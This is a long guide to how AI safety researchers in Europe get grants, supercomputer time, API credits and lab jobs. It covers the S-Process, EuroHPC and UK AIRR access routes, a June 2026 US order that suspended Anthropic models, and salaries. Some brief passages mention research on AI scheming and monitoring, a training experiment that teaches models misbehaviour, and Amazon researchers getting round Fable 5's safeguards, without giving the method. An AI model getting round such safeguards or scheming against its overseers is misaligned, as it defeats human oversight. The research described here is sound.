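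In Europe, Coefficient Giving has funded a building (LISA), a fellowship (LASR Labs) and a group leader (Maksym Andriushchenko in Tübingen, who received $1 million). Only Andriushchenko's funding is a research grant in the usual sense. LASR selects its own fellows, so Coefficient Giving may partly fund a fellow who never applied to it. Someone starting out is more likely to receive its money through a programme like this than to win a grant from it directly.

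Much more money may be coming. Stan links the next wave of donations to the stock-market listings of two AI companies, which would let employees and early investors sell shares and donate the proceeds. Reid (2026) reports in *$3.5 Billion in Additional Commitments to GiveWell's Recommendations for 2027–2028* that Coefficient Giving and Good Ventures are already spending faster, partly because they expect other donors to follow. But the commitments Reid announces are for global health, so they are not evidence of a larger budget for AI safety. Donations that depend on share prices could also fall quickly.

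### The Survival and Flourishing Fund and Lightcone Commons

The Survival and Flourishing Fund distributes money for Jaan Tallinn, the Estonian programmer who helped create Skype. It asks several evaluators to judge applications and combines their views using a method called the S-Process. Lightcone Commons, a platform that Oliver Habryka launched in 2026, uses the same method to serve many donors at once.

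*Introducing Lightcone Commons* (Zvi Mowshowitz, 2026) describes a grantmaking process in which each participant estimates the value of giving each applicant a first sum of money, then a second, and so on. The participants then take turns giving money to the applicant where they estimate it will add the most value, given what that applicant has already received.

Suppose two evaluators each have $100,000 to give to a group in London and a group in Prague. The numbers are their scores, invented for this example, for how useful each $100,000 would be.

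| | First $100,000 to London | Second $100,000 to London | First $100,000 to Prague |
|---|---|---|---|
| Evaluator 1 | 10 | 4 | 6 |
| Evaluator 2 | 9 | 3 | 5 |

If the two evaluators decided separately, both would choose London and Prague would get nothing. Under the S-Process, Evaluator 1 goes first and gives London $100,000. Evaluator 2 then funds Prague, because a first $100,000 for Prague is worth 5, while a second $100,000 for London is worth 3.

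Under the S-Process, one enthusiastic evaluator with enough money can fund a project that all the others consider worthless. At the Alignment Project, by contrast, a proposal that failed any one of five criteria was rejected. The S-Process should therefore be more likely to fund unusual ideas, as well as bad ideas that appeal to one evaluator.

The Survival and Flourishing Fund's evaluators have little time to investigate applications. Mowshowitz has taken part four times. After the third, he wrote in *The Big Nonprofits Post 2025* that he had spent well over the required hours and still could not seriously investigate every promising application, so he relied on rules of thumb. In 2021 he had struggled to find enough applicants worth funding, but by 2025 there were more good ones than the fund could support.

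Lightcone Commons accepts applications from companies, non-profits and individuals. Applicants answer only four questions, about their work, their plans for the money, the people involved and the practical details. Lightcone Commons expected to distribute about $20 million in its first round, which closed on 23 August 2026, with recommendations due two months later. A second round should finish in January 2027.

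Evaluators receive 2% of the money that passes through them, and the platform takes 3%. Those fees are modest if the evaluators choose well, but the platform is too new for anyone to know whether they do.

### Smaller and more specialised funders

The Frontier Model Forum, an industry body that frontier labs set up, has announced grants through its AI Safety Fund. In one round, 11 organisations shared more than $5 million, an average of at least $450,000 each, according to its *Announcement of New AI Safety Fund Grantees*. Apollo Research in London received one of these grants for a project on monitoring AI agents for scheming (secretly pursuing goals of their own) without access to their internal workings. The fund had asked for proposals on a few topics, including biosecurity and tests of AI agents, so it suited organisations that already worked on one of them.

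The Cooperative AI Foundation funds research on a narrower subject, how AI systems can cooperate with each other and with people. Coefficient Giving and the Long-Term Future Fund, a smaller grant-maker that pools money from many donors, have both paid people changing careers to study or try out research for a limited time. Their terms change often, so applicants should check them before resigning from a job.

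### How a person without an employer gets a grant

Many funders can pay only organisations. The Alignment Project deals with this by pairing an independent researcher with a host organisation, usually after the researcher has applied. The host signs the agreement, receives the money and passes it on, and is responsible if something goes wrong. Independent researchers can also work as paid consultants on someone else's project, since AISI lets hosts spend part of a grant on consultants.

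The host may employ the researcher or pay them as a contractor. A contractor usually has no employment protections and has to arrange their own tax and insurance.

Some philanthropic funders pay people directly, which is simpler but leaves them in much the same position as a contractor. A grant that sounds like a generous salary may therefore be mediocre. Lena's full-time salary would be about €57,100, but employing her would cost the university about €75,000. To work independently with the same standard of living and protection, she would need a grant of roughly €75,000, plus the cost of a desk, computing and travel. An applicant who asks only for their old salary is in effect taking a pay cut of about a quarter.

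Residence permits can also be an obstacle. An EU citizen can live in Prague or Berlin on a grant, but someone from India or Brazil whose permit depends on a job may not be able to accept a grant unless a host employs them.

### The risk of short grants

Suppose an independent researcher in Prague began a 12-month Alignment Project grant in March 2026. She would have expected to apply for more money in the summer, when AISI had said the second round would open. By August she would have learned that it probably wouldn't. She would then have had to apply to Lightcone Commons, a funder she might never have heard of, before its first round closed on 23 August, with perhaps five months of results to show. If she missed that deadline, Lightcone Commons' second round would finish only about two months before her money ran out.

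Even when a round opens on time, a researcher on a one-year grant has to start looking for the next one about halfway through. At a success rate of 7.5%, an average applicant would need to apply nine times for an even chance of winning a grant. Researchers with good results will do much better than average, but a short grant leaves little time to produce them.

Short grants also make it harder for group leaders to hire. The Alignment Project preferred work to start within about two weeks of signing the agreement, although applicants could build recruitment time into their plans. If filling a post takes four months of an 18-month grant, the new researcher gets only a 14-month job, and good candidates may prefer a three-year job elsewhere.

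Researchers usually reduce the risk of a grant not being renewed by combining it with other funding, which AISI allows if they declare it. The group leaders in Tübingen have posts at their institute, so if their UK grant isn't renewed, they will only need to find money for their staff. A researcher who lives on the grant alone would also need to replace their own salary.

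## How do researchers outside companies get computing power and access to models?

Researchers outside the frontier labs use their university's own processors, rent them from a cloud company, or apply for time on a public supercomputer. Supercomputer time is free, but the main European call can take three months from a finished proposal to the first experiment, and most awards last three to twelve months. Only the companies that own closed models such as Claude and GPT can provide access to them. In June 2026, a US government order led Anthropic to switch off its two most capable models for every customer for nearly three weeks.

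### What a safety experiment needs

To study how training changes a model, researchers need a model they can download and processors to train it on. In *Inoculation Midtraining with Learned Neologisms*, O'Brien, Young and colleagues (2026) tried to stop a model from picking up bad habits along with good ones. They trained an open model from Nvidia on invented documents in which AI systems misbehave only in a "quarantine" setting. Then they trained it to give harmful medical, financial and sporting advice, with a label marking the setting as quarantine. Without the label, the model gave risky advice in 21% of test answers, compared with 49% for a similar model that had not been trained on the invented documents.

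The Nvidia model has 120 billion parameters. By a common rule of thumb, training all of them takes about 16 bytes of memory per parameter: two for the parameter itself, two for the direction in which training should change it, and twelve for records that the training procedure keeps. That comes to 1.92 terabytes. An H100, the Nvidia processor that many laboratories use, has 80 gigabytes of memory, so training needs at least 24 of them. Running the finished model takes two bytes per parameter, or 240 gigabytes, which fits on four H100s.

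O'Brien and colleagues also tried versions with 30 billion and 550 billion parameters, and the positive results did not reliably carry over to them. A team that could afford only the middle size might have reported a clear success. (A cheaper method, openly instructing the model to give bad advice during training, also did as well or better overall.)

Many useful experiments are much smaller. *AI Alignment via Incentives and Correction* (2026) reports training runs on two H100s, sometimes with a third to test the model during training. The experiments in *Hidden-State Privacy Has an Empty Middle* (2026) ran on machines with one processor each and cost about $1,220 in rented computing, with H100s at $3.03 an hour. Only 112 of the roughly 300 H100-hours were productive. The rest went to idle time, restarts and failed launches, so a budget that covers only the final experiments is probably far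 too small.

To test a closed model, researchers need API credits rather than processors. They could run Claude on a supercomputer only if Anthropic gave them its parameters, so free GPU-hours would not help them test whether Claude deceives its users. API credits normally don't give researchers access to a model's internal activity, which most interpretability research requires.

Many projects need both computing power and access to models. In the quarantine experiment, language models graded many of the answers, work that would have taken people months. The lead organisation, Geodesic Research in Cambridge, had time on a British supercomputer, and OpenAI and Anthropic gave it API credits.

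### What universities already have

Evidence on how much compute academics have is limited and a little dated. *$100K or 100 Days* (Khandelwal et al., 2024) surveyed 50 researchers at 35 institutions. About two-thirds rated their satisfaction with their computing resources at three or less out of five, and only about one in ten could use H100s, then the most sought-after processors. The sample was small, and dissatisfied researchers may have been more likely to respond. Some of Europe's largest public supercomputers have also opened since the survey.

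The same researchers found that a model with a billion parameters, originally trained in three days on 64 processors, could be trained in 18 days on four. That saves a group from buying 60 processors, but a doctoral student who waits 18 days for each result can't try many ideas in a year.

### Applying to EuroHPC

EuroHPC's public call for AI research, "AI for Science and Collaborative EU Projects", is a little broader than its name suggests. It covers machine learning, language models and "ethical" AI as well as AI in chemistry or physics, so a safety experiment on an open model should fit.

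EuroHPC JU's *Call for Proposals for AI for Science and Collaborative EU Projects* (2025) is open to public bodies and to scientific users with or without a national or European grant. Companies can apply only for projects that an EU programme such as Horizon Europe funds. Lena, the hypothetical doctoral student in Munich, wouldn't need her own grant, but her supervisor would probably lead the application.

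Eligibility for researchers in the UK and Switzerland depends on the supercomputer. EuroHPC JU lists both countries as eligible for supercomputers acquired before 2020, along with Norway, Serbia, Turkey and Ukraine. CINECA's *EuroHPC Projects* warns that host centres can add restrictions, so a group in Oxford or Lausanne should check for these before writing a proposal.

Applicants then choose one of the four systems in the call: LUMI in Finland, Leonardo in Italy, MareNostrum 5 in Spain or MeluXina in Luxembourg. LUMI has AMD processors and the others have Nvidia ones. Most AI safety code is written for Nvidia, so moving it to LUMI can take some work. Parts of a machine may also be full when a call closes.

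EuroHPC accepts applications at any time but reviews them in batches after fixed cut-off dates, which in 2026 have been six to nine weeks apart. The next cut-off is 11 December 2026 at 10:00. EuroHPC has not listed any dates for 2027, although the call runs until the end of 2033.

After the cut-off, technical staff check whether the project can run on the chosen machine, and outside experts judge it on three criteria: excellence, innovation and impact, and quality of implementation. EuroHPC then makes awards to proposals that pass, first come, first served, so applying early should help when a machine is nearly full.

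Successful applicants get access within a month of the cut-off and keep it for six months. If Lena's group applied by 11 December, it could start by about 11 January and keep access until around 11 July. A group that finished its proposal just after this year's 30 June cut-off had to wait until the next one on 1 September, and then perhaps another month for access. That wait is longer than most short fellowships, so a fellow can realistically use EuroHPC only if their mentor already has an allocation.

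Computing time is free. In return, users acknowledge EuroHPC in their papers, help with its publicity events and write a report at the end.

EuroHPC's other access routes suit earlier-stage or larger projects. The dates below come from *How to access European supercomputers in 2026*, a guide by IT4Innovations, the Czech national supercomputing centre.

| Type of access | Purpose | Deadlines in 2026 | Time to a decision | Length of award |
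|---|---|---|---|---|
| Benchmark | Testing how code performs | First of every month | 3 weeks | 3 months |
| Development | Writing and improving code | First of every month | 3 weeks | 12 months |
| AI for Science | AI research | Six cut-offs | 1 month | 6 months |
| Regular | Large projects in any field | 30 March, 4 September | 4 months | 12 months |
| Extreme Scale | The largest projects | 4 May, 19 October | 6 months | 12 months |

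A group new to supercomputers might sensibly start with Development access, which lasts a year and has a deadline every month. IT4Innovations also points applicants to EPICURE, a free service that helps users adapt their code.

### Companies and AI Factories

Small companies get much faster service from EuroHPC than universities do. LUMI's *EuroHPC JU access calls for AI Factories* describes three levels of access for industry. Playground access provides a small amount of computing within two working days. Fast Lane provides up to 50,000 GPU-hours, with approval within four working days. Large Scale access covers bigger requests and has two cut-off dates a month. All three are free for small and medium-sized AI companies that want to develop something new, while other firms can pay commercial rates.

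A three-person AI safety start-up in Prague could therefore get 50,000 GPU-hours within a week, while a professor in the same city might wait up to three months. The difference makes some sense, because EuroHPC's experts have to compare scientific proposals and start-ups can run out of money while they wait. But academic safety researchers often have tight deadlines too.

The industry routes are part of the AI Factories, centres built around supercomputers suited to AI. They offer training and technical help as well as computing power. By April 2026, there were 19 AI Factories and 13 smaller "Antennas" (EuroHPC JU, 2026). EuroHPC can now also support AI Gigafactories, which will be larger.

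Most AI Factories focus on particular industries. When EuroHPC JU (2025) announced the six newest, it listed subjects such as health, agriculture, green energy and cybersecurity. The Spanish factory plans to develop "trustworthy" AI for human, animal and environmental health, and the Romanian one will offer tools for responsible AI. None of the six descriptions mentions alignment. This needn't stop safety researchers from using the machines, but the local advisers may know more about hospital data than about testing models for deception.

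### What 60,000 node-hours buys

*EuroHPC Compute Grant*, written by a member of one winning team, describes an award of 60,000 node-hours on the MeluXina supercomputer over six months, worth about $300,000 at commercial prices. Each of MeluXina's GPU servers has four A100s, an older Nvidia processor, so the team received 240,000 GPU-hours, worth about $1.25 each.

The valuation looks reasonable, since renting an H100 cost $3.03 an hour in the privacy study and an H100 trains language models roughly two or three times as fast as an A100. The award would be enough to run about 55 A100s continuously for six months, or to cover the privacy study's computing, including the wasted hours, several hundred times.

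The MeluXina award is still tiny compared with what a large language-model project uses. OpenEuroLLM (2025), a project to build open models for all the EU's official languages, received more than 10 million GPU-hours on LUMI, Leonardo, MareNostrum 5 and JUPITER in Germany. That is about 42 times as much, and some of the processors are much newer.

A 2024 presentation by Stylianou, of the Cypriot supercomputing centre EuroCC Cyprus, puts EuroHPC's total capacity at 43,476 graphics processors across eight systems. Running for a full year, these would provide about 380 million GPU-hours. OpenEuroLLM's award would be under 3% of that, and the MeluXina award about 0.06%. A few dozen safety projects the size of the MeluXina award would hardly affect other users. For a safety group, the harder part is likely to be finding someone who can write a good technical proposal and then use 55 processors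 efficiently.

### The UK's AI Research Resource

The UK has public supercomputers for AI, called the AI Research Resource (AIRR). The main one is Isambard-AI in Bristol, with 5,448 Nvidia GH200 chips, each of which combines a graphics processor like the H100 with an ordinary processor. As of June, the second was Dawn in Cambridge, with 1,024 Intel processors (*AIRR advanced supercomputers for the UK*). On 15 October 2026, UKRI replaced Dawn with Zenith, a new machine in Cambridge, in its main call for newcomers.

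| Route | Who can lead a project | GPU-hours | Time to use them | Status |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gateway | Researchers with a contract at an eligible UK organisation | Up to 10,000 | 3 months | Open |
| Rapid Access | Small and medium-sized UK organisations developing AI products | Up to 20,000 | 3 months | Open |
| AI open access | In universities, lecturers and above | 50,000 to 1.4 million | 6 or 12 months | Closed 17 July 2026 |

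The Gateway route is the obvious place for a university researcher to start. According to UKRI's *Isambard-AI and Zenith AIRR supercomputers*, one member of staff does a light review of each application and places it in one of three tiers. Every fortnight, UKRI gives the available computing hours first to the top tier and then to the middle one, choosing partly at random when there aren't enough hours for everyone. People in the top tier who have never used AIRR have priority. Access should begin about a month after the application.

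A partial lottery is a fair way to choose between proposals that a short review can't rank, and it helps people without a track record. It is less convenient for anyone who has to plan an experiment around a fellowship or conference deadline. UKRI doesn't carry unsuccessful applications over to the next fortnight, but researchers can apply as often as they like.

Ten thousand GPU-hours is enough to run four or five GPUs continuously for three months, or 24 GPUs, the number a 120-billion-parameter model needs, for about 17 days. Users who have spent 90% of their hours can ask for another 50%. MATS's top compute budget for a technical fellow would rent nearly 16,000 H100-hours at the price above, so a fellow can have more computing time than a university researcher with a Gateway award.

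The project lead's contract has to last longer than the project, so an independent researcher or someone on a 13-week stipend at LASR Labs couldn't lead one. UKRI also asks how each project supports government priorities such as economic growth, health and safer streets. Its examples of suitable research include algorithms that resist attacks or explain their decisions, which gives safety researchers a way to make their case.

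Larger projects had to wait for the government's *AI open access call*, which set aside up to 8 million GPU-hours, about 17% of what Isambard-AI can provide in a year. An earlier call for large projects, which closed in January, offered 2 million hours from UKRI across two machines.

The priorities for the 8 million hours were materials, fusion, medicine, engineering biology, quantum technology and "AI for scientific discovery". AI safety was not among them, although the last category included new algorithms and software tools. Applicants reviewed up to five of one another's proposals each, and anyone who missed the review deadline was disqualified. UKRI designed the process so that applicants could not improve their own chances by marking down a rival. However, the reviewers of a proposal on deceptive language models may well have worked in an unrelated field, such as using AI to design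 batteries.

Start-ups supported by the UK government's £500 million Sovereign AI fund can also get up to a million GPU-hours each, according to the University of Bristol's *Isambard-AI supercomputer powers £500m UK Sovereign AI fund*.

### A safety project on Isambard-AI

Geodesic Research, an AI safety group, got its time on Isambard-AI for the quarantine experiment through AISI, not by any of the routes above. *Applying for Access*, from BriCS, the Bristol centre that runs the machine, doesn't mention AISI. It directs most people to UKRI, start-ups to the Sovereign AI fund, and Bristol's permanent academic staff to a small allocation of their own.

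The quarantine paper has seven authors, including one who works at AISI and another at OpenAI. It isn't clear whether those connections led to the computing time and credits, or whether the collaborations came later. But AISI apparently has no public form for requesting computing time, so working with someone there is probably the best way to find out what is possible. This is another advantage of being in London or Cambridge.

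### Switzerland, France and Germany

Switzerland's main public supercomputer, Alps, is in Lugano and has more than 10,000 GH200 chips, about twice as many as Isambard-AI. ETH Zurich and EPFL lead the Swiss AI Initiative, which uses a large share of Alps. In 2025 the initiative said its share was more than 20 million GPU-hours a year, twice OpenEuroLLM's entire award.

The initiative used Alps to train Apertus, a family of language models it released in September 2025 with the training data and methods. Companies that let people download a model usually keep its training data secret. If an Apertus model repeats a false claim or describes itself as dangerous, anyone can search the training data for the cause, even without access to Alps.

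France's Jean Zay supercomputer is open mainly to researchers at French institutions. An international group of volunteers and academics used it in 2022 to train BLOOM, an early open language model.

The JUPITER supercomputer, at Jülich in western Germany, ranked fourth in the world in 2025. It belongs to EuroHPC but isn't available through the AI for Science call. A German group that needs a machine of that size can apply to EuroHPC for Regular or Extreme Scale access or use Germany's national calls, but it should expect to wait months.

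### Credits and other help from companies

Companies mainly help outside researchers by giving them processors, API credits and special access to models. Nvidia and Amazon mostly provide processors. *DOG-DPO* (2026), an American paper on training models to be safe, acknowledges support from both companies' academic programmes. It also acknowledges the US National Science Foundation, two public computing schemes, a cloud-credit service and the Foresight Institute, a non-profit that supports AI safety projects. Researchers who combine that many sources spend a lot of time on applications and reports. In Europe, Amazon's cloud business also promised credits to the Alignment Project.

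OpenAI and Anthropic have both run programmes that give researchers API credits. OpenAI has offered up to $1,000 per project and made decisions every three months. Anthropic has offered credits specifically for AI safety and alignment research and made decisions monthly. Both companies change their terms from time to time.

Whether $1,000 is enough depends on the experiment. The quarantine study had 35 models to test, one for each combination of seven model versions and five training datasets. Suppose a language model grades 5,000 answers from each, reading 1,000 tokens (words or parts of words) per answer. At $3 per million tokens, grading all 175 million tokens would cost $525. Tests of AI agents use far more tokens because the agent rereads its earlier work at every step. If one attempt at a task takes two million tokens, 500 attempts cost $3,000 at the same price.

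Credits give researchers the same product that other customers get, including its safeguards, which can be a serious problem for safety research. Anthropic released its Fable 5 model in June 2026 with classifiers, separate AI systems that screen for dangerous requests about subjects such as hacking. Anthropic set them to block many harmless requests too, as a safety margin. When they block a request, an older model, Opus 4.8, answers instead.

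Anthropic tells users when this happens, but an automated experiment that doesn't check for the notices would record answers from two models as if they came from one. Removing the blocked answers would still leave a gap where the most dangerous abilities might show up. Anthropic also keeps customers' Fable data for 30 days, which could rule the model out for someone like Lena, who works with medical images.

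Researchers need a special arrangement to find out what Fable 5 can do without its safeguards. Before the launch, AISI, the US government and several private organisations spent thousands of hours in total trying to break those safeguards, according to Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026). Mythos 5, the same model with fewer safeguards, went only to a small group of trusted partners for defensive cybersecurity. A university group can't buy either kind of access with credits. It can report weaknesses it finds in Fable 5 through a public scheme that Anthropic set up in the summer, but the scheme doesn't include access to a less restricted model.

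### The US order of June 2026

A US directive that restricted foreign nationals' access to Anthropic's most advanced models no longer applies. The directive was unusually broad, and the European AI Forum, an association of European AI organisations, warned about it in its spring newsletter.

Anthropic released Fable 5 and Mythos 5 on 9 June 2026. On 12 June, the US Commerce Department sent it a private letter that required government permission before any foreign national could use either model. *Anthropic suspends all access to Mythos model* (Gold, 2026) cites a report that Anthropic would need a licence for the "export, re-export or domestic transfer" of the models. The rule covered foreigners inside the United States, including Anthropic's own staff, so a French MATS fellow would have needed permission in Berkeley as well as in London.

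Anthropic had no reliable way to check users' nationality immediately, so it switched off both models for everyone. Its other models stayed available.

The government had learned of a report by Amazon researchers who had found a way around Fable 5's safeguards and used it to identify software vulnerabilities. Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) argues that the method revealed nothing special, because several weaker models could find the same vulnerabilities. Anthropic nevertheless trained a new classifier that blocks the method in more than 99% of cases.

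On 26 June, the US government let some American organisations use Mythos 5 again. It lifted the controls on both models on 30 June, and Anthropic restored access on 1 July. *US govt lifts export restrictions on Anthropic's Fable 5 AI model* (Ghaffary and Eastland) reports that the company had agreed to work with the government on standards for future models.

The US Commerce Department reserved the right to bring back the licence requirement if circumstances change or Anthropic breaks its commitments, according to The AZB's *Anthropic Export Controls*. It is still unclear whether export law can be used this way. At the government's request, and without any formal export control, OpenAI limited the first release of GPT-5.6 to partners the administration had approved.

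A newer American rule sounds similar but concerns chips. BIS (2026), the Commerce Department's export control agency, announced it in mid-November. Suppliers need a licence to send advanced chips to a data centre if they know it will provide large amounts of computing to companies from China and certain other countries. The threshold given in Katten's *Commerce Department Releases New Export Rules For Advanced AI Chips* (2026), a law firm's summary, corresponds to roughly 760 H100s. The rule doesn't ban American chips in Europe, and it shouldn't affect a European university that rents a few dozen processors for its own research.

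The June order lasted 19 days, almost a third of a nine-week Pivotal fellowship, and this summer's cohort began in June. The same delay would be a nuisance in a four-year doctorate. Most fellows could have switched to another model, but anyone studying Fable 5 in particular would have had to wait without knowing for how long.

The European AI Forum's *EAIF newsletter* (2026) concludes that Europe should invest much more in advanced models of its own. That is a reasonable response for hospitals and governments that depend on AI every day, but it would help safety researchers less, because they also need to test the American models that people use. For questions that don't depend on a particular company's model, researchers can already protect themselves against losing access by working on a downloaded model such as Apertus, since nobody can switch off a copy on a university's own disks.

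## What research jobs do companies and non-profit laboratories offer?

Most of frontier labs' safety research jobs in Europe are in London. Google DeepMind has a large team there, and Anthropic has a team that is hiring only unusually strong candidates. OpenAI has promised to do alignment work in London, but the safety jobs it has advertised there mainly involve detecting misuse. Advertised salaries go up to £370,000 at Anthropic and £200,000 at Apollo Research, an independent laboratory. For people with little research experience, the clearest route into these jobs is the Anthropic Fellows Program, which pays £2,310 a week for four months but doesn't sponsor visas.

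### Where the frontier labs are hiring

Google DeepMind employs about 2,000 people in the UK, according to Tech.eu's *OpenAI to establish London as biggest research hub outside the US* (2026). Only a small fraction of them work on severe risks from advanced AI. The team that does was hiring scientists and engineers in London in July, according to Google DeepMind's *Research Engineer, AGI Safety and Alignment, DeepMind* (2026). Some of its sub-teams look for sources of misalignment in Gemini, the company's main family of models, and try to fix them. Another builds controls to limit the damage if one of the company's own AI agents turns out to be misaligned. The team wanted people for both kinds of work, and for interpretability and "amplified oversight", which means using AI to help people judge work too complex for them to check alone.

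Anthropic had about 200 staff in London in April 2026 and was taking office space for 800, according to Eastern Eye's *Inside Anthropic and OpenAI's push to make London their next big base*. Alignment researchers may not benefit much from this expansion. In its London job advertisement, *Research Engineer / Scientist, Alignment Science*, Anthropic says that the team's hub is in San Francisco, that growth there has priority, and that London applicants may not hear back unless they are an unusually strong fit.

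The London posts cover AI control and stress-testing. AI control means keeping a model safe even if it is trying to cause harm. In stress-testing, researchers deliberately create a model with a known fault, such as a tendency to deceive, and study how the fault arises. Anthropic's *Research Scientist, Interpretability* job is based in San Francisco, so a European who wants to do interpretability at Anthropic would probably have to move.

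Anthropic also hires in Zurich, but mainly to build models. The *Research Engineer / Research Scientist, Pre-training* job is on a team that trains models to handle images and other material besides text. A second Zurich job is closer to safety research because it is in post-training, the later stage that shapes a model's abilities, alignment and safety. Lena, the hypothetical doctoral student in Munich, would have less paperwork in Zurich than in London because of free movement.

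In February 2026, OpenAI announced that London would become its largest research centre outside the United States. It had about 30 researchers there at the time, and promised that London staff would be responsible for parts of its evaluation, alignment and reliability work. According to RTÉ's *OpenAI to open first permanent London office in 2027*, the new office will have room for 544 people, compared with about 200 staff of all kinds in London when OpenAI announced the office.

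The vacancies so far suggest a different emphasis. OpenAI's *Protection Scientist Engineer, Integrity* is a London job building systems that detect scams, harmful conversations about suicide, or attempts to get round a model's safeguards. It includes on-call shifts and sometimes disturbing material. *Data Scientist, Safety*, also at OpenAI in London, includes measuring how much abuse there is and how often the systems for catching it make mistakes. Both jobs could prevent serious harm, but neither is mainly alignment research. OpenAI's *Researcher, Alignment Science* is based in San Francisco, while its *Researcher, Training* is a London job developing the company's main models.

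Mistral, a Paris company and Europe's best-known developer of language models, doesn't seem to have a comparable alignment team. It has signed the EU's code of practice for general-purpose AI, which commits companies to assess and reduce severe risks from their most capable models, so it needs some people who can do that. But this work is probably closer to product testing than to open-ended research.

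### Scientists and engineers

Traditionally, a research scientist chooses the questions and designs the experiments, and a research engineer builds the software needed to run them on large models. Suppose a team wants to know whether training an AI agent on longer tasks makes it more deceptive. The scientist decides what counts as deception and which comparison would reveal it. The engineer gets the training to run reliably on hundreds of processors and builds a tool for searching thousands of results.

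Formal requirements for scientists and engineers differ most clearly at Google DeepMind. Applicants for *Senior Staff Research Scientist, Gemini Safety Post-Training, DeepMind* need a doctorate or equivalent experience, six years in machine learning and at least one scientific publication. The July engineering post required a bachelor's degree or equivalent and three years of relevant experience, but no publications. The scientist's job is also much more senior, so this comparison exaggerates the difference. Some engineering posts are further from research. *Research Engineer, Frontier Safety Mitigations, DeepMind* (2026) requires five years of software development, including three years of testing, maintaining or launching products.

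Elsewhere the scientist and engineer jobs have largely merged. Anthropic uses a single advertisement for both in London and wants people who could describe themselves as both. One of its interpretability posts involves analysing experiments as well as building tools for other teams. Engineers can therefore do research at these companies even if they have never published a paper, but a scientist who can't program will struggle to get in.

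### Interviews

Apollo Research describes its interviews in unusual detail. Candidates have a screening interview, a take-home test of about two and a half hours, three technical interviews and a final conversation with Marius Hobbhahn, the chief executive. According to Apollo Research's *Research Scientist/Engineer (Science of Scheming)*, the technical interviews resemble the job and don't include LeetCode-style puzzles, the short algorithm problems that programmers practise for job interviews. Apollo suggests that candidates prepare by building a test of an AI agent in Inspect, AISI's free software for evaluating models.

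In a newer advertisement, *AI Security Researcher*, Apollo Research lets candidates use AI tools for the take-home test but holds them responsible for everything they submit. This seems sensible, because people at Apollo use AI agents extensively in their work, and scores on a standard coding test had almost no relation to how mentors later rated MATS fellows.

Anthropic conducts all interviews for its London alignment jobs in Python. It asks for a bachelor's degree or equivalent experience, but doesn't require a formal qualification in machine learning.

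### Advertised pay

Anthropic now advertises salaries of £260,000–£370,000 for alignment research in London, up from £250,000–£270,000 in an earlier version of the same advertisement. By a rough calculation, someone on £260,000 takes home £150,000, seven times the minimum UK doctoral stipend.

Google DeepMind and OpenAI gave no salary in the London safety advertisements described above. Their American salaries, including those in OpenAI's *Researcher, Preparedness*, a job assessing catastrophic risks, give a rough idea of the pay. The table also includes two Anthropic jobs in Europe that are not in safety, one of them from *Research Engineer, Science of Scaling* (2026).

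| Employer | Job | Place | Advertised annual salary |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | Alignment research | London | £260,000–£370,000 |
| Anthropic | Scaling research (not safety) | London | £260,000–£630,000 |
| Anthropic | Pre-training (not safety) | Zurich | CHF 280,000–680,000 |
| Apollo Research | Research on scheming | London or San Francisco | £100,000–£200,000 |
| Apollo Research | AI security | London | £144,000–£189,000 |
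| Google DeepMind | Senior safety scientist | US rate; London also possible | $262,000–$365,000 |
| OpenAI | Catastrophic risk research | San Francisco | $310,000–$460,000 |

These figures leave out shares in the company, which can become worth more than the salary, or nothing at all.

Anthropic's scaling job has the same minimum salary as its alignment job in London, but its maximum is 70% higher. The scaling advertisement may cover more senior grades, so the difference doesn't necessarily mean that Anthropic pays less for safety work. But a researcher who could do either job can see that the highest advertised salary is for work that makes models more capable.

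Apollo pays much less than Anthropic, but still several times what a university would. In its advertisement for the security job, Apollo also promised to raise salaries "meaningfully" soon. That job pays only about a tenth more in San Francisco than in London.

### Apollo Research as a company

Apollo Research began as a project under a fiscal sponsor, a charity that holds money and takes legal responsibility for a project that isn't itself a charity. Apollo Research (2026) announced in January that it was becoming a public benefit corporation, an American type of company that can pay profits to its shareholders but whose directors must also consider its stated public purpose. Anthropic has the same legal form.

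The new company raised money from investors led by the venture capital firm 50Y, mainly to build products. It also bought the non-profit's intellectual property at a price set by an outside valuation firm, so that charitable money did not simply become private property. Philanthropy still pays for some of its policy work and research.

Apollo made the change mainly because demand for its research and testing was growing faster than a non-profit could meet. It tests models for OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta and other developers. It also sells Watcher, a program that monitors AI coding agents and can, for example, stop one that is about to leak a password. Apollo Research's *Apollo Update May 2026* describes a monitoring team with a research half and a product half, each using what the other learns.

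Investors could push Apollo towards whatever sells, so it has reserved one of its three board seats for a "mission director" who is independent of the company and its funders and is allowed to put the mission first. The first, Daniel Kokotajlo, is a former OpenAI researcher known for his forecasts of AI progress. If the board grows to six, a second mission director will join. Either way, mission directors would hold a third of the seats, so they could be outvoted unless they have special powers. In January Apollo was still working on further safeguards.

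The change probably means researchers are better paid and depend less on the next grant. It also makes some of Apollo's income depend on companies whose models it tests. A developer that disliked Apollo's findings could stop inviting it back, but it could do the same to a non-profit, which would also need the developer's permission to test an unreleased model.

Researchers at Apollo Research work mainly on scheming. In May the company said that testing today's models had become its second priority, after finding out whether future models will develop bad preferences by default and whether training against those preferences will fail. It has also advertised for evaluation engineers, who test models from the major labs every couple of weeks, and for software engineers to build the tools its other staff use. Apollo has offices in London and San Francisco, planned to open one in Washington in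 June, and can sponsor British and American visas.

### Smaller laboratories

The other independent employers in Europe differ in legal form. Conjecture, in London, is a venture-backed private company. Marek Rosa, who made his money in video games, founded GoodAI in Prague and paid for its early research himself. The Alignment of Complex Systems Research Group, also in Prague, is part of Charles University. SaferAI is a French non-profit that assesses how well AI companies manage risk. The Effective Altruism jobs board has listed a research scientist or engineer post there, based in Paris or London. Fellowship alumni have founded a few more organisations, such as PRISM Evals.

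At a non-profit of this size, the security of a permanent contract depends on the next grant. An organisation with ten staff and two donors may have to cut half its jobs if one donor leaves. Applicants can reasonably ask how many months of salaries the organisation has in the bank and when its largest grant ends.

A small laboratory can give researchers more responsibility than a frontier lab would give someone of the same age. It may also have fewer senior colleagues to learn from and less computing power, though not always. Apollo, for example, effectively sets no limit on its engineers' spending on AI model use.

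### The Anthropic Fellows Program

Anthropic launched its Fellows Program in December 2024 for 10 to 15 people, who would each spend six months on a safety project. *This Anthropic Fellowship Offers $3,850 a Week* (Rumage, 2026) reports that fellowships now last four months, several cohorts start each year, and more than 200 people have taken part.

Fellows in Britain receive £2,310 a week, twice LASR Labs' rate, or about £39,000 for the whole programme. American fellows receive $3,850 a week, worth about a quarter more than the British stipend. Each project also gets about $15,000 a month for computing, close to the most that MATS offers. Fellows can use a shared workspace in London or Berkeley, or work remotely from anywhere in the UK, the US or Canada.

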